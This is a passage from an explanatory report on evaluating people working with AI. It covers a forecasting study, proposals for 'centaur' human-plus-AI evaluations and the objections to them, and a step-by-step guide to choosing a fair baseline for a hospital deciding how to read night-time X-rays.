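The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people alone. Nine of them nearly matched the market, and another nine did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. These groups were small and sorted after the fact, so the study can't show that the way people used AI caused the difference. But it suggests that the results of testing "people with AI" depend heavily on which people are tested.

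### Proposals to test people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose that researchers make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They argue that testing AI alone encourages developers to build systems that replace people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the method in more detail. Performance, Y, depends on the computing budget, K, and the minutes of human time, L:

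Y = f(K, L)

Setting K to zero gives the score for people alone, and setting L to zero gives the score for AI alone. Researchers would report both, along with the joint score and how much an extra minute of human time adds to it. A law firm could then judge how much of a lawyer's time is worth paying for, which it couldn't do from a single comparison between AI and lawyers. If an AI scored 70 alone, 78 with ten minutes of a lawyer's time and 79 with twenty, the first ten minutes would probably be worth paying for, but the next ten probably wouldn't.

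Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position* and suggest a first experiment. Software developers would fix real problems from open-source projects, and researchers would compare developers alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working at separate times. The researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, how often developers were right to accept or overrule the AI, and whether developers were better at working without it afterwards. *CentaurEval* (2025) already compares people, AI and teams of both on coding problems.

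The obvious objection to testing with people is that it takes weeks, while a test of AI alone can run overnight. Kulveit and colleagues would keep the AI-only tests for screening, use simulated users during development, and bring in real people when a system is close to release. They accept that simulated users don't get tired and have fewer human biases. This is a serious weakness, because much of the trouble comes from tiredness and bias.

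Another objection is that people vary too much for the results to be repeatable. Kulveit and colleagues reply that standard methods, such as testing the same person with and without AI, can deal with this. They admit that skill at working with AI is a particularly important source of variation and needs a separate measure. Joint tests therefore still leave the problem of choosing a baseline, because a model paired with an expert user will produce a very different result from the same model paired with a beginner.

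The most fundamental objection is that the team may not be the best option. In the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than either doctors or doctors with AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that medicine's long experience of trying to measure quality of care is a reason for caution. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where a human partner made a real difference to a computer's play only from about 1994 to 2004. If medicine or forecasting follows the same pattern, a joint score will measure the worse of the two options. This is a good reason to include AI alone in every joint test, as both proposals do, but not to avoid such tests. Many organisations will keep a person in charge whatever the scores are, and they need to know how much that helps or harms their results.

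### Choosing a baseline for a decision

Someone deciding whether to use an AI system can choose the right comparison based on that decision. For example, a small hospital might have a junior doctor read X-rays at night and a radiologist check them in the morning.

1. State the decision. The hospital is deciding how to get X-rays read at night, not whether AI is better than radiologists.
2. Find out who would do the work without AI. Here it is the junior doctor. If nobody would do it, compare the AI with having no answer, or with something free, such as a base rate or a market price.
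3. Add any better option the organisation could afford. If the hospital could pay a radiologist elsewhere to read the X-rays remotely, that radiologist belongs in the test.
4. Test several of these people in their normal conditions. They should work at night, with their usual references and the usual mix of patients, most of whom have nothing seriously wrong.
5. Match the numbers on each side. Compare one reading with one reading, a panel with a panel, and an average with an average. If the AI gets several attempts, so should the people.
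6. Test the arrangement the hospital would really use. If the junior doctor will see the AI's answer, measure the doctor alone, the AI alone and the doctor with the AI.
7. Put a cost on delay and on each kind of mistake, and decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A missed fracture and a missed collapsed lung shouldn't count the same, and the test needs enough serious cases to show how often each reader misses them.
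8. Repeat the test when the model, the staff or their tools change.
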